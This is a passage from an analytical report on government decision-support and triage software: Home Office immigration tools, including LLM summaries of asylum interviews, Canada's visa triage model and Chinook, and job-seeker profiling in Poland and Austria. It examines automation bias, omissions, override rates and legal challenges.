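A more serious criticism is that officials lack guidance. Some guides tell them to check the main record, but none explains what to look for there or how to weigh it. To detain someone lawfully, the Home Office must consider how soon it can remove them, what risk they pose to the public and how vulnerable they are. An accepted recommendation does not show that anyone considered these factors. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International said officials sometimes accepted recommendations without giving reasons.

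The Home Office replies that IPIC only makes recommendations, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also says that IPIC involves no profiling, although according to Privacy International the department said the opposite in its own data protection assessment. The ICO accepted the Home Office's account in November 2024 when deciding whether the department could withhold documents, but it did not examine how thoroughly officials reviewed the recommendations. The absence of targets removes one pressure to accept recommendations, but officials may still not use their freedom to reject them. The second-official test could help to show whether they do.

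### Who comes up next

IPIC also lists its recommendations in order of priority. Managers choose which kind of step a group of officials will work on. Under some of the rules, they can filter the list by age, nationality, or when and where people report to the Home Office, and a "get next" function then presents cases in the resulting order. The department's equality assessment mentions using filters to find people for charter flights, whose passengers may all need to have the same nationality.

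The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only recommends which case an official should prioritise, "so as to progress that case towards some form of conclusion". Privacy International argues that this understates its role, since a recommendation that someone is suitable for removal leads to steps towards removing them. Both descriptions fit, because IPIC is both a triage system and a decision support system.

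As with flagged benefit claims, reviewing each case carefully does not correct how the cases were selected. An official can reject a recommendation, but the system has no option for questioning a filter that put one nationality at the front of the list. People of that nationality may then face removal sooner than others in the same legal position.

### A missing option

Another Home Office tool shows how a screen can discourage officials from choosing an outcome without making it harder to select. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, introduced in November 2022, helped officials with quarterly reviews of people required to wear a GPS ankle tag as a condition of immigration bail. Officials entered details of the case, and the tool produced a "harm score" that set a minimum time on the ankle tag. It then recommended either keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint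 scanner.

The tool could not recommend ending the tracking. The training materials told officials to consider whether tracking was proportionate, but according to Privacy International the review forms had no standard text for removing the condition. An official who wanted to end the tracking therefore had to depart from both the recommendation and the form. The later quality check also treated the two tracking options differently. It could send back a decision to switch someone to the handheld tracker, but an official who kept someone on the ankle tag apparently only received feedback.

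Officials carried out 1,768 reviews between May and August 2023 and ended the tracking in 0.9% of them, or about 16. The tool's design may have contributed to the low rate, but the figure is weak evidence of this without a comparison to reviews done by hand. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it improved efficiency. Privacy International has a letter from May 2024 that still refers to a recommendation from an automated tool.

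### Summaries for asylum officials

Officials who decide asylum claims have to read interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more and compare the applicant's account with what the Home Office knows about the country. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to condense the transcript into a short document. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat-based assistant that finds and summarises relevant passages in the department's country information. Officials still have the transcript, and they need to open the full country document before relying on it.

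The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes how the department tested both tools, each in two decision-making units.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
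| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Users who answered the survey | 26 | 39 |
| Would continue using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the usual time for reviewing a transcript. Officials took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one, so they probably still read much of the transcript. These figures are rough because officials logged their own cases, the Home Office picked units that were available, and its evaluation does not mention assigning the tools at random.

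Technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before officials saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and officials decided those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested only summaries that a specialist had approved, though the specialists may have missed some defects. The Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions and found their quality similar with and without the tool, but this does not show what officials would do with a defective summary.

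Their checks also affect the time saved, because the 23 minutes cover only the officials deciding the cases. If a specialist spends 23 minutes checking each summary against the transcript, the office saves no time overall. It could check only a sample, but most of the defective summaries would then reach officials, up to 90 for every 1,000 interviews at the pilot's rate.

Even with the approved summaries, 6 of the 26 officials who answered the survey were not fully confident in the information, and only 11 thought they got the right amount of information. To keep the pilot simple, the designers did not include references showing where in the transcript each statement came from, and some officials said they saved little time as a result. The officials interviewed did not think the summaries had influenced their decisions, but, as with the colour ratings on visa applications, it is hard for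 people to notice such an influence on themselves.

Fewer users doubted the policy search tool. 79% were confident that it represented the country information accurately, and 5% were not. Some users still saw no benefit over searching the documents directly.

The project used ChatGPT-4, according to *Automating the hostile environment*, an article by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. Newer models may well leave out less information. The Home Office would need to measure the error rate again whenever it changed the model, because a figure from 2024 is weak evidence of how often a system built on a later model makes errors.

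### One answer missing

Officials can sometimes recognise a wrong score by comparing it with other information. Allegheny County's screeners sometimes noticed that a score didn't fit the family's records, and participants in the Dutch survey experiments could see that a prediction conflicted with other evidence. When a summary leaves something out, the remaining text may be true and consistent, so it gives the official no reason to question it.

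In this invented example, a woman tells an interviewer that the police in her country are looking for her. Four of her answers matter most.

| Answer | What she says | What the summary includes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Police held her for four days in June 2021, after a protest | Police detained her for four days in June 2021 |
| 58 | Police came to her parents' house in August, looking for her | Police later looked for her at her parents' home |
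| 64 | She flew out in September on her own passport | She left by air in September on her own passport |
| 112 | Her uncle paid a border officer to let her through | Nothing |

A person wanted by the police would not normally expect to get through an airport on her own passport, and an official who relies on the summary will see no explanation of how the claimant did. The official concludes that the police were not looking for her and refuses the claim. Answer 112 would have led the official to ask instead whether border officers in that country take bribes. If the country information shows that they often do, her departure no longer counts against her, and the official might well believe the rest of her account.

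Some obvious checks would miss this. Comparing each sentence of the summary with the transcript would reveal no mistake, because every sentence is accurate. References in the summary would make that comparison quicker, but a link to answer 64 would not take the reader to answer 112. A manager who compared the refusal letter with the summary would find that they agreed.

Reading the whole transcript would reveal the omission if the official were still reading carefully at answer 112. A quicker check is to search the transcript for words such as "airport", "passport" and "border" before making a finding against the applicant. The official could also write to her about the problem before refusing, which would work even if the interviewer had never asked about it. Software could shade the parts of the transcript that the summary covers, so that the official could skim the rest for anything important.

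Specialists could measure how often this happens by listing the important facts in a sample of transcripts before reading the summaries. If they read the summary first, they may look mainly for the facts it mentions.

An omission can also work in an applicant's favour. Suppose the missing answer had put her arrest in 2019, contradicting answer 31. An official who never saw the contradiction might grant a claim that needed further questioning. The woman could appeal a wrongful refusal by pointing to answer 112, but she would have no reason to challenge a wrongful grant of asylum. Mistaken approvals are therefore less likely to come to light, as with green visa applications in Croydon.

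The policy search tool can fail in the same way. It might correctly report that the police in a country usually protect women from violent relatives, but omit that they rarely do so in one region. Opening the full document is a good safeguard if the official reads beyond the passage the tool summarised.

### Time to check

The officials who need to make these checks are under heavy pressure. In *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), John Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, reported that 84% of the officials who answered a survey thought senior managers put quantity before quality. He found that only 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 had reached a satisfactory quality score, against a target of 75%. The Home Office's own figure was 62%. Officials typically left the job after about 11 months, which means many of those using the tools will have had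 little experience of what a full transcript contains.

The interviews could also miss important facts. More than 80% of officials thought the standard two-hour interview was too short. In some files, inspectors found that officials had asked applicants to limit their answers and had not explored important facts properly. If the interviewer cuts the woman off before she mentions her uncle, the transcript will lack that detail too, so comparing it with the summary will not help, but asking her about the problem before refusing her application still would.

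The technical specialists may not reliably catch errors either. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the specialists' work every two months, but some units were not doing this. Only 38% of the checks that were done on decisions were satisfactory.

When inspectors surveyed officials in July 2025, the policy search tool had reached every unit. Of the 252 officials who answered a question about AI, 95 had used policy search, 6 had used the summary tool and 142 had used no AI. Seventy-two agreed that the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information, and 21 disagreed. These ratings are hard to interpret because at least 28 of the people who gave them had said they had never used any AI tools.

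Inspectors also found that officials had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. The Home Office does not permit Copilot for this work, and managers said they had dealt with these cases. Unapproved use is especially risky with summaries because specialists cannot check summaries they don't know about.

### Rollout and legal objections

In *Asylum* (Norris, 2025), a written answer to Parliament in November 2025, the minister said that all asylum officials had access to policy search and that the Home Office planned to roll out the summary tool fully in the new year. In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that officials could not use the summary tool to decide a claim because it was only an aid. The tool does not recommend a verdict, but the official in the invented interview still reaches the wrong one.

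In a legal opinion for Open Rights Group, reported by the immigration law site EIN, lawyers similarly distinguished software that indexes or organises existing sources from the two asylum tools, which "create new text" for the official to consider. A search engine may miss a page, but it still shows the official the original wording of the pages it finds. With a summary, the software determines both which facts are included and how they are worded. Open Rights Group says asylum seekers could use the opinion to challenge decisions made with the tools, although a legal opinion does not bind a court.

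Open Rights Group added in a January 2026 policy paper that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English brings further risks of inaccuracy and misinterpretation. The pilots were too small to test fully whether the tools affected some groups differently. Foxglove, one of the groups that challenged the visa streaming tool, asked for the summary tool's equality assessment, but the Home Office refused to release it, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. Foxglove wants the rollout paused until the government explains how it will deal with the errors.

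Applicants could help to find those errors. The woman in the example knows what she said about her uncle and would probably notice at once that it was missing. But the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses the tools in their cases, according to *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, a SOAS page about a parliamentary event on the legal opinion. If the department sent each applicant the summary in a language they could read and gave them a few days to reply, it could correct some omissions before they led to a refusal. This would lengthen each case, and applicants would have little reason to point out omissions that helped them, so specialists would still have to look for those.

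## Canadian visitor visas: both kinds in one process

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses two tools on visitor visa applications from abroad. A triage system sorts the applications into tiers and approves part of the simplest ones. Chinook, a decision support system based on Microsoft Excel, then displays applications to the officers who decide them.

An applicant has to pass two tests. *Eligibility* covers the conditions of the visa, including whether the officer is satisfied that the visitor will leave Canada on time. *Admissibility* covers reasons for keeping someone out, such as a criminal record or a security risk.

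### From application form to tier

Meera and Leela are invented applicants. Both are retired teachers in Delhi, and each wants to spend six weeks with her son in Toronto. They have similar pensions and savings, but Meera visited Canada in 2019 and Leela has never been abroad.

The software first applies "officer rules", which experienced officers wrote. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, explains that these rules pick out applications that show signs of a problem or need another document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. An officer handles these in the ordinary way. A second set of rules, which a machine-learning program derived from past cases, sorts the remaining applications into three tiers. In Tier 1, the software approves eligibility, and an officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision.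 In Tier 2 (medium complexity) and Tier 3 (high complexity), an officer decides both eligibility and admissibility.

The program builds a decision tree, a series of either-or questions that divides past applications into ever smaller groups. According to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a law firm's account based partly on released government documents, it looks for groups that consistently had the same outcome and turns them into rules. A threshold sets how consistent a group must be. In an invented example with a 99% threshold, the program would make a rule for retired people who had visited Canada before if officers had approved 1,990 out of 2,000 of them (99.5%), and Meera would be in Tier 1. If officers had approved 1,800 out of 2,000 retired people with no earlier travel (90%), Leela would have to wait for an officer.

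IRCC keeps the actual rules secret to prevent fraud, but it has disclosed that an approval to visit Canada in the past ten years can help an application be classed as routine. A Director General, a senior manager, approved the officer rules and so became the decision-maker of record for every automatic approval of eligibility.

IRCC introduced the system in 2018 for online applications from China and India, the two largest sources of applications. In January 2022 it updated both models and added a third for all other countries. By then the system had helped process more than a million applications, according to IRCC (2022). IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister, describes all three models as working the same way. The department's current list of its tools, *Uses of technology across the department*, includes the overseas visitor visa model under both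 automated decision-making and triage. Both entries are right, since the software makes a finding about Meera but only sorts Leela's application.

### How much time the fast tier saves

IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, claims that the system can assess non-complex files for eligibility 87% faster. A press release four months earlier had said only that routine files "can be assessed 87% faster", which sounds as if it covers the whole application. The table uses mostly invented figures to show the difference between speeding up the eligibility assessment and speeding up the whole application.

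| Tier | Applications | Officers would refuse | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Tiers 2 and 3 | 600 | 146 | 24% |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to check eligibility and ten more for everything else. If "87% faster" means 87% less time, eligibility time falls to 1.3 minutes and the whole application takes 11.3 minutes instead of 20, a saving of 44%. The office as a whole saves less, because most applications are outside Tier 1 and officers fully examine some Tier 1 applications as a check. If they examine a tenth of Tier 1, the system speeds up 360 of the 1,000 applications and saves about 16% of all staff time, which is still useful.

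Nalbandian reports that IRCC checks Tier 1 approvals by giving officers 10% of these applications every day without telling them that the model has approved them. From the launch until February 2020, the officers agreed with the model on 99% of the applications they checked. The 1% in the table comes from this result. DWP does something similar with low-risk requests for benefit advances.

The model can agree with officers and still be wrong, because it was trained on their decisions. If officers are too lenient towards some applicants, the model will repeat the error. IRCC also tracks whether visitors break the rules after they arrive, which is better evidence of accuracy because it doesn't depend on an officer's opinion of the file.

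The sample also cannot reveal the opposite error, in which the model leaves a straightforward application out of Tier 1. Approval rates in the other tiers would help, since every approval there is an application that an officer approved and the model did not. IRCC released rates for each tier up to 28 January 2020, according to Meurrens Law, but these predate the 2022 models. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says that officers still approve most of the applications sent to them by a similar tool, which handles requests to extend a visit.

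### What officers are not told

The UK Home Office let visa officials see an application's colour, which IRCC tries to avoid. According to IRCC's impact assessment, which *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analyses, officers don't know the rules behind the sorting or the automatic approvals and receive no information about the system's analysis.

Officers can still work out part of the result. An officer with Meera's file must know that she passed the eligibility test, because officers have instructions not to reopen that question unless new information comes up. An officer deciding Leela's eligibility can guess that the model didn't approve it. The blind sample makes this guess a little less certain. In the example, officers fully examine 640 files, 40 of them from Tier 1, so the guess would be right 94% of the time. IRCC seems to expect officers to notice, since it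 teaches them that the lack of an automatic approval is not a reason to refuse.

Officers aren't told why the model sorted an application as it did, and this affects the two women differently. If the model put Leela in Tier 3 because of some pattern in old files, her officer can't treat that pattern as evidence against her, which protects her from automation bias.

In Meera's case it could hide a mistake. The database might have attached another woman's 2019 visit to her record. An officer might notice that her passport, issued in 2015, contains no Canadian visa, but has no particular reason to look without knowing that the approval rested on that visit. Nalbandian also worries that the instruction not to revisit eligibility encourages officers to assume that the model is right. This is a fair concern, but the system would save no time if officers rechecked every approval.

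IRCC could use its blind sample to get some of the benefit of openness without the bias. Officers would record their own decision before seeing the model's reason, much as call screeners in Allegheny County make a recommendation before they run the risk tool. The officers could then report reasons that didn't fit the file.

A few results of the automated review do reach officers. IRCC's *Processing aids* says Chinook displays notes from the review, such as whether the applicant is a minor or has other open applications. This appears to conflict with IRCC's *Digital Platform Modernization* (2022), which described Chinook as separate from the analytics tools and "not linked to them in any way". These notes are much less likely to bias an officer than a risk rating, since the officer can check the facts in them, but software still selects which facts they include.

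### Why a system that never refuses can still disadvantage people

None of IRCC's tools can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. This limit is valuable because a fault in the model cannot by itself cause a visa refusal. The model may still disadvantage some applicants, since an automatic approval gives Meera a benefit that Leela doesn't get.

The most obvious advantage is time. Whether Leela also gains depends on how the office uses the time it saves on files like Meera's. In the example, it saves 3,132 minutes, or almost five for each of the 640 files that officers still fully examine. If officers spend that time on those files, Leela may get a quicker or more careful decision. If the office uses it to take on more applications or reduce staff, she gains nothing. IRCC says the tools let officers concentrate on complex cases, but acknowledges in its briefing for the minister that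 complexity will always be a key factor in how long an application takes. Das and colleagues point out that the people who benefit most already had the easiest cases.

Meera also avoids the risk of an officer misjudging whether she will go home on time. Officers might wrongly refuse five out of every hundred people like Leela for this reason. The model accounts for very little of this difference in risk, because the blind sample suggests that officers would have approved 99% of Tier 1 anyway. Automation therefore spares people like Meera a risk of about one in a hundred. Leela's risk would be unchanged unless officers now judge her more harshly.

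They might, because the model has taken away the easy files. In the table, an officer who sees every application refuses 15%, while one who sees only Tiers 2 and 3 refuses 24%. An officer used to refusing a quarter of their files may begin to expect a problem in each one. IRCC's training is meant to prevent this. The department could check whether it works by running the current model on old applications and comparing refusals among those outside Tier 1 before and after each launch. Because China and India got the system four years before other countries, changes in the other countries over those years would help separate its effect from general trends.

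The fast tier can also carry old mistakes forward. If an officer wrongly refused Leela in 2018, she has no earlier approval to count in her favour. Whole groups can be affected in the same way, through a feedback loop like the one alleged in the UK visa system. If officers used to refuse people from one region too often, that group's approval rate will fall short of the model's threshold, however honest its members are. Tracking how visitors behave won't reveal this, because the people refused never arrive.

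### The official assessment and the applicants' accounts

IRCC published its impact assessment of the visa model in January 2022, as the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires. The assessment gives the system an impact level of 2 out of 4, or "moderate", but rates its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software makes only positive findings. This reasoning considers the model's effect on Meera but not how her advantage affects Leela.

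The form discourages detail. Das and colleagues counted 65 questions about risk, only nine of which called for a long written answer. The assessment refers to bias tests, audit trails and records of overrides, but many of these documents are not public, so outsiders have to trust the results.

The National Research Council, a federal research body, peer-reviewed the model in 2018. It called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" and praised the decision tree for its transparency. It endorsed retraining every three months and suggested that IRCC also try more complex methods, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the decision tree because people can follow how it reaches a result. A member of the project told Nalbandian that less transparent models had performed only slightly better.

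Nalbandian objects that this was the government reviewing itself. A more important limitation is that the review dealt mainly with how IRCC built the model, and hardly at all with how officers behave once the model has sorted their work. It also came more than three years before the extension to all countries. According to the catalogue entry for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the review does not cover everything in the Directive, which the government adopted later.

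Das and colleagues compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. They used software to group the posts by topic, then read the three groups specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the total. People wanted to know how much money was enough, whether an American visa would help, and when they would hear back. One described a friend who had wanted to change planes in Canada during a layover of about four hours. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stay, and an officer refused him a transit visa because of his finances. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but IRCC had already refused them once and she was afraid to apply again.

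The researchers identified three gaps between the official account and the applicants' experience. Applicants have to guess at the model's logic, which officials can inspect. Applicants also think their nationality and place of application affect their chances, although the official documents describe one uniform procedure. Finally, applicants may miss a wedding or a birth while they wait, although the assessment treats the effects of a decision as moderate and reversible.

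The last point is persuasive, because a visa that arrives after the birth does not reverse the harm. But the posts contain little information about the triage model. Applicants rarely mentioned algorithms, officers made all the refusals, and waits can be long for many reasons. People who got a quick approval also had less reason to ask strangers for advice. IRCC would have to publish waiting times by tier and nationality to show how much of the delay comes from the sorting.

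### Chinook and the condensed file

Leela's application now goes to an officer. IRCC's official case system spreads each file over several screens, which load slowly in offices with poor internet connections. Chinook, a tool IRCC introduced in March 2018, copies the main details into a spreadsheet and shows them in one window. It became widely known only in 2021, when the government described it in a court case brought by Abigail Ocran, a Ghanaian woman whose study permit application IRCC had refused.

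Balakrishnan (2021), in *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*, used the court papers to explain how Chinook works. Officers can view many applications on one sheet, and assistants can add short summaries of an applicant's finances and travel history. If the officer decides to refuse, a "notes generator" offers a multiple-choice list of reasons and produces matching text. Officers in the field can also enter "risk indicators" and keywords that flag certain applications. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) adds that keywords can work in an applicant's favour, for example by marking a trip to a wedding as urgent.

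An officer who reads a file through Chinook relies on its selection of facts, even if, as IRCC stresses, Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and recommends nothing. Leela's bank statement might show a large recent deposit, which she explains in a letter as the proceeds from selling a flat. If Chinook's summary mentions the deposit but not the letter, the officer may suspect that someone lent her the money to impress the visa office. As with AI-written summaries of asylum interviews, the omission can mislead the officer even though everything on the screen is accurate.

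Officers are also supposed to read the documents, and a message in Chinook reminds them that it does not replace this. But Balakrishnan reports that Chinook doesn't record whether they open the full file. This makes Chinook's main benefit, faster processing, hard to interpret. IRCC measured an efficiency gain of 18–30% in 2020 and elsewhere claims that offices can process up to 35% more applications. An office that handles 35% more applications with the same staff spends 26% less time on each. IRCC attributes the gain to shorter waits for screens to load, which wouldn't harm Leela. But officers would also work faster if they had stopped opening letters like hers, and the productivity figures would look the same. A log of which documents officers open would help distinguish these explanations.

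The notes generator particularly affects refusals, because officers have to give reasons for them. Writing those reasons takes more thought than choosing a ready-made paragraph, and it can be a useful check. An officer who tries to explain why Leela's money is insufficient may go back to her documents and find the letter.

Ocran's lawyer suggested that Chinook had led to more refusals. IRCC refused 34% of study permit applications in 2018, 40% in 2019 and 53% in 2020. The timing fits this claim, but the refusal rate had already been rising slowly before Chinook, applications had grown enormously, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. Because Chinook was optional, IRCC could have run a randomised trial like Larimer County's and learned much more.

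Chinook is still in use, and IRCC is testing a cloud-based version. The department expected to complete an impact assessment of it in the fall of 2023, but its current list of tools still shows the assessment as "in progress".

### Chinook in the Federal Court

A refused applicant can ask Canada's Federal Court to review the decision. The court considers whether the officer's decision was reasonable and the process was fair, but does not normally decide whether the person should get a visa.

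In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant whom IRCC had refused a work permit argued that artificial intelligence, in the form of Chinook, had made the decision. Justice Brown rejected this because an officer had made it. He accepted that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence", but considered this irrelevant to whether the decision was reasonable, writing that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance". Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, notes that nobody had explained to the court how Chinook worked. That may be why the judge described a spreadsheet tool as artificial intelligence.

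Later that year, the applicant in *Raja* argued that Chinook let officers process applications too fast to assess them properly. He lost because he had no evidence that the tool had affected his own case. In *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, Karas and Asadi (2026) conclude from these cases that an applicant has to connect Chinook to a specific error, not just object to it in general.

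Applicants have done better by challenging the officer's reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the court set aside a study permit refusal that consisted largely of stock phrases and made no sense on the facts. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer had ignored the applicant's explanation of her study plan. Justice Grammond did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but warned that if such a tool gives an officer "a truncated vision of the application", the decision may well be unreasonable.

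*Mehrara* (2024) shows the strength and the limits of this approach. An officer doubted that a self-employed workshop manager from Iran had a sensible reason to study in Canada, and refused the application. The court set the refusal aside because the officer's reasons did not address the applicant's detailed evidence about career and business plans. It did not find that Chinook had caused the error or made the process unfair.

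On this approach, Leela would have a good case if her refusal cited a suspicious deposit and never mentioned the flat. She would not need to prove what the officer had seen on the screen. But the remedy would apply only to her application. If the cause was a summary that regularly leaves out such letters, other applicants would keep receiving the same kind of refusal, and many would find a court case too expensive.

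Anyone trying to prove that Chinook was at fault would have trouble finding the evidence. IRCC told officers to delete the spreadsheets every day, partly for privacy reasons. Officers copied their reasons and any risk indicators into the official system, but not their working notes. The applicants in *Mehrara* argued that the court should have had the deleted material. According to *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary on the case from Administrative Law Matters, Justice Battista replied that an officer's private thoughts are only marginally relevant, since the court reviews the reasons given. But the judge warned that systematic deletion is not best practice.

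A further concern is that a biased pattern could reach an officer through a risk indicator that looks like an ordinary warning. Since 2023, IRCC has used a machine-learning tool to find patterns in confirmed fraud, which help it choose applications for extra verification. IRCC says that deciding officers do not see the tool's output directly. In *Mehrara*, the evidence showed that IRCC also had safeguards between the tool and the indicators in Chinook, and that the applicants' file had no indicator. The court therefore did not have to consider the effect of a biased indicator.

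The triage models are even harder to challenge this way. Prehar argues that approving eligibility automatically is already an interim decision. Karina Juma, a founder of the monitoring group AIMICI, goes further in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026), arguing that if how a tool sorts or presents a file leads an officer to a different outcome, the tool has in effect made a recommendation. A refused applicant would have to show that this happened without knowing the rules or the tier.

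## Job seekers in Poland and Austria: when advice decides the help on offer

The public employment services of Poland and Austria each built software that recommended one of three groups for every unemployed person and left the final choice to an official. This resembled decision support because the official could reject the recommendation, but critics argued that the software was really sorting people, since the group affected which courses, subsidies and other help a person could get. Both systems led to court cases, but only the Austrian judges considered whether officials or the software had made the choice.

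### Twenty-four questions

Poland introduced its system in 2014, when help was scarce. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on any employment programme. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, explain that the law gave priority to groups that together made up about 90% of the unemployed, which left local offices to choose among them. These offices belonged to local government, so the labour ministry could not give them orders, but it could draft the rules and supply the software.

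According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, policy-makers justified taking some of that choice away by criticising the old system as opaque, inconsistent between areas, and open to "creaming", or helping the people who are easiest to place in jobs. They presented the new tool as objective and officials' own assessments as subjective.

An official interviewed each unemployed person and completed a 24-item questionnaire. The software already held the answers to eight questions, such as age, sex and education, and the official chose from set answers to the other sixteen. The software gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points, with more points for worse prospects. Some points counted towards the person's "distance from the labour market" and the rest towards their "readiness" to work. The software multiplied the points by coefficients,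 added them up and compared the result with fixed boundaries between groups. For example, with invented coefficients of 1 for distance and 2 for readiness, and boundaries at 20 and 50, someone with 18 points for distance and 11 for readiness would score 40 and be in the middle group.

The law called the groups "profiles" and tied different help to each.

| Profile | Help available | Planned share at first | Planned share later |
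|---|---|---|---|
| I | Job placement, and some other services if justified | 20% | 15% |
| II | The full range, including training and subsidised jobs, if there was money | 60% | 70% |
| III | No regular programmes, only special ones that hardly existed in practice | 20% | 15% |

People in profile II also had more duties and could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate. People in profile III did not have to look for work, but they could not demand help finding it.

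The ministry chose the shares in the table and then adjusted the scoring until it produced those shares in the pilot data. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that nobody did a statistical analysis of what people needed or estimated their chances of finding work. When the ministry changed the target from 20–60–20 to 15–70–15, it expected to reclassify more than a tenth of the unemployed, hundreds of thousands of people whose circumstances had not changed.

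Some of the questionnaire's fixed answers also departed from the law. The ministry's regulation required offices to consider a person's "reasons" for registering, but the questionnaire accepted only one main reason. Someone who wanted both a job and the free health insurance that came with registration had to choose, and the scoring treated an interest in insurance as a sign of lower employability. People also had to say what they could do to improve their chances. The ministry's handbook counted every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a good sign, including a willingness to work without a contract, although the Labour Code requires a written one.

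### Why officials rarely changed a profile

Officials had to justify changing the recommended profile, but not accepting it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the rate of changes below 4%. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, put it below 1% and attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions and a belief that the tool was objective. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the decision to scrap the system, the computer made the final decision in many areas but was only part of a broader diagnosis in others.

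A low override rate could also mean that the advice was good. An employment service could test the possible explanations by changing one thing at a time in randomly chosen offices.

| Possible explanation | What the service could try | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is good | Have officials assess some people without seeing the recommended profile | They nearly always choose the same profile |
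| Officials defer to the software | Give officials invented files, some with a plainly wrong profile attached | They choose the wrong profile more often than officials who see the file alone |
| Officials lack time | Allow longer interviews | They change more profiles |
| Having to justify a change deters them | Ask for a reason whether they accept or change the profile | They change more profiles |

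Officials can have more than one reason for accepting a profile. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 people, officials who cannot see the profiles reach a different result in 150 cases, while those who can see them change only 30. Good advice could explain 850 of the 970 acceptances, but something else must explain the other 120. If longer interviews raised the number of changes from 30 to 80, lack of time would explain 50 of those 120.

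As with Canada's visa model, even perfect agreement between officials and software would not prove the profiles right. The service would also need to know whether the help worked. Polish records could not show how people in profile III would have done on a course, because they did not get the regular programmes. This is a form of the selective labels problem. The service could have found out by offering courses to some of them by lottery and comparing how many in each group found work.

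The ministry's change of target shares is some evidence against the "good advice" explanation. An official with a settled view of a reclassified person could agree with the old formula or the new one, but not both. If the change reclassified 10% of people, such officials would have disagreed with at least one of the formulas in 5% or more of all cases. That is higher than the reported rate at which officials changed results. The evidence is inconclusive because the later formula may have been much better than the earlier one, and the reported rate may come mostly from the period when the later formula was in use.

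The rate also leaves out some disagreement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note that officials sometimes adjusted the answers they entered to get the result they wanted. An official who thought someone belonged in profile II could choose a slightly more favourable answer and then accept the software's recommendation, without having to justify a change. A log of edited answers would reveal some of this, as would an unusual cluster of scores just inside the boundary of profile II, if the counts on either side changed smoothly.

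*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on a standard machine-learning dataset in which a reviewer could significantly change the overall results despite a limit on how often they could depart from the software's advice. For example, if 200 out of 1,000 people in Poland were in profile III and officials changed 4% of the 1,000 profiles, all from III to II, 40 of the 200 would gain access to the regular programmes. Whether that is an improvement depends on whom the officials choose. Tschiatschek and colleagues warn that reviewers can work against a policy's goals as well as correct its mistakes.

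### The Polish ruling

The ministry kept the scoring secret, arguing that people would manipulate their answers if they knew how it worked. Panoptykon obtained the questionnaire and formula after an administrative court confirmed in a 2016 case that the formula was public information.

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system on procedural grounds. The constitution requires a statute to specify which personal data the offices can use for profiling, but the minister had listed the data in a regulation instead. The Tribunal also observed that the questionnaire changed the regulation's factors by making them more specific. A new government abolished profiling in 2019.

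The ruling did not settle whether officials or the software had chosen people's profiles. Parliament could have met the Tribunal's main objection by moving the list of data into the statute, but as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out, the scoring would still have differed from the law.

### Estimating the chance of a job in Austria

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing its own system, AMAS, in 2016. It tested AMAS from late 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for counsellors in January 2021. AMAS used statistics to estimate how likely someone was to work for a certain number of days within a certain period.

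*Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's supreme administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), lists the model's ten inputs: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, employment history, the regional job market and how long the person had been registered. The model did not consider motivation, addiction, debt or housing.

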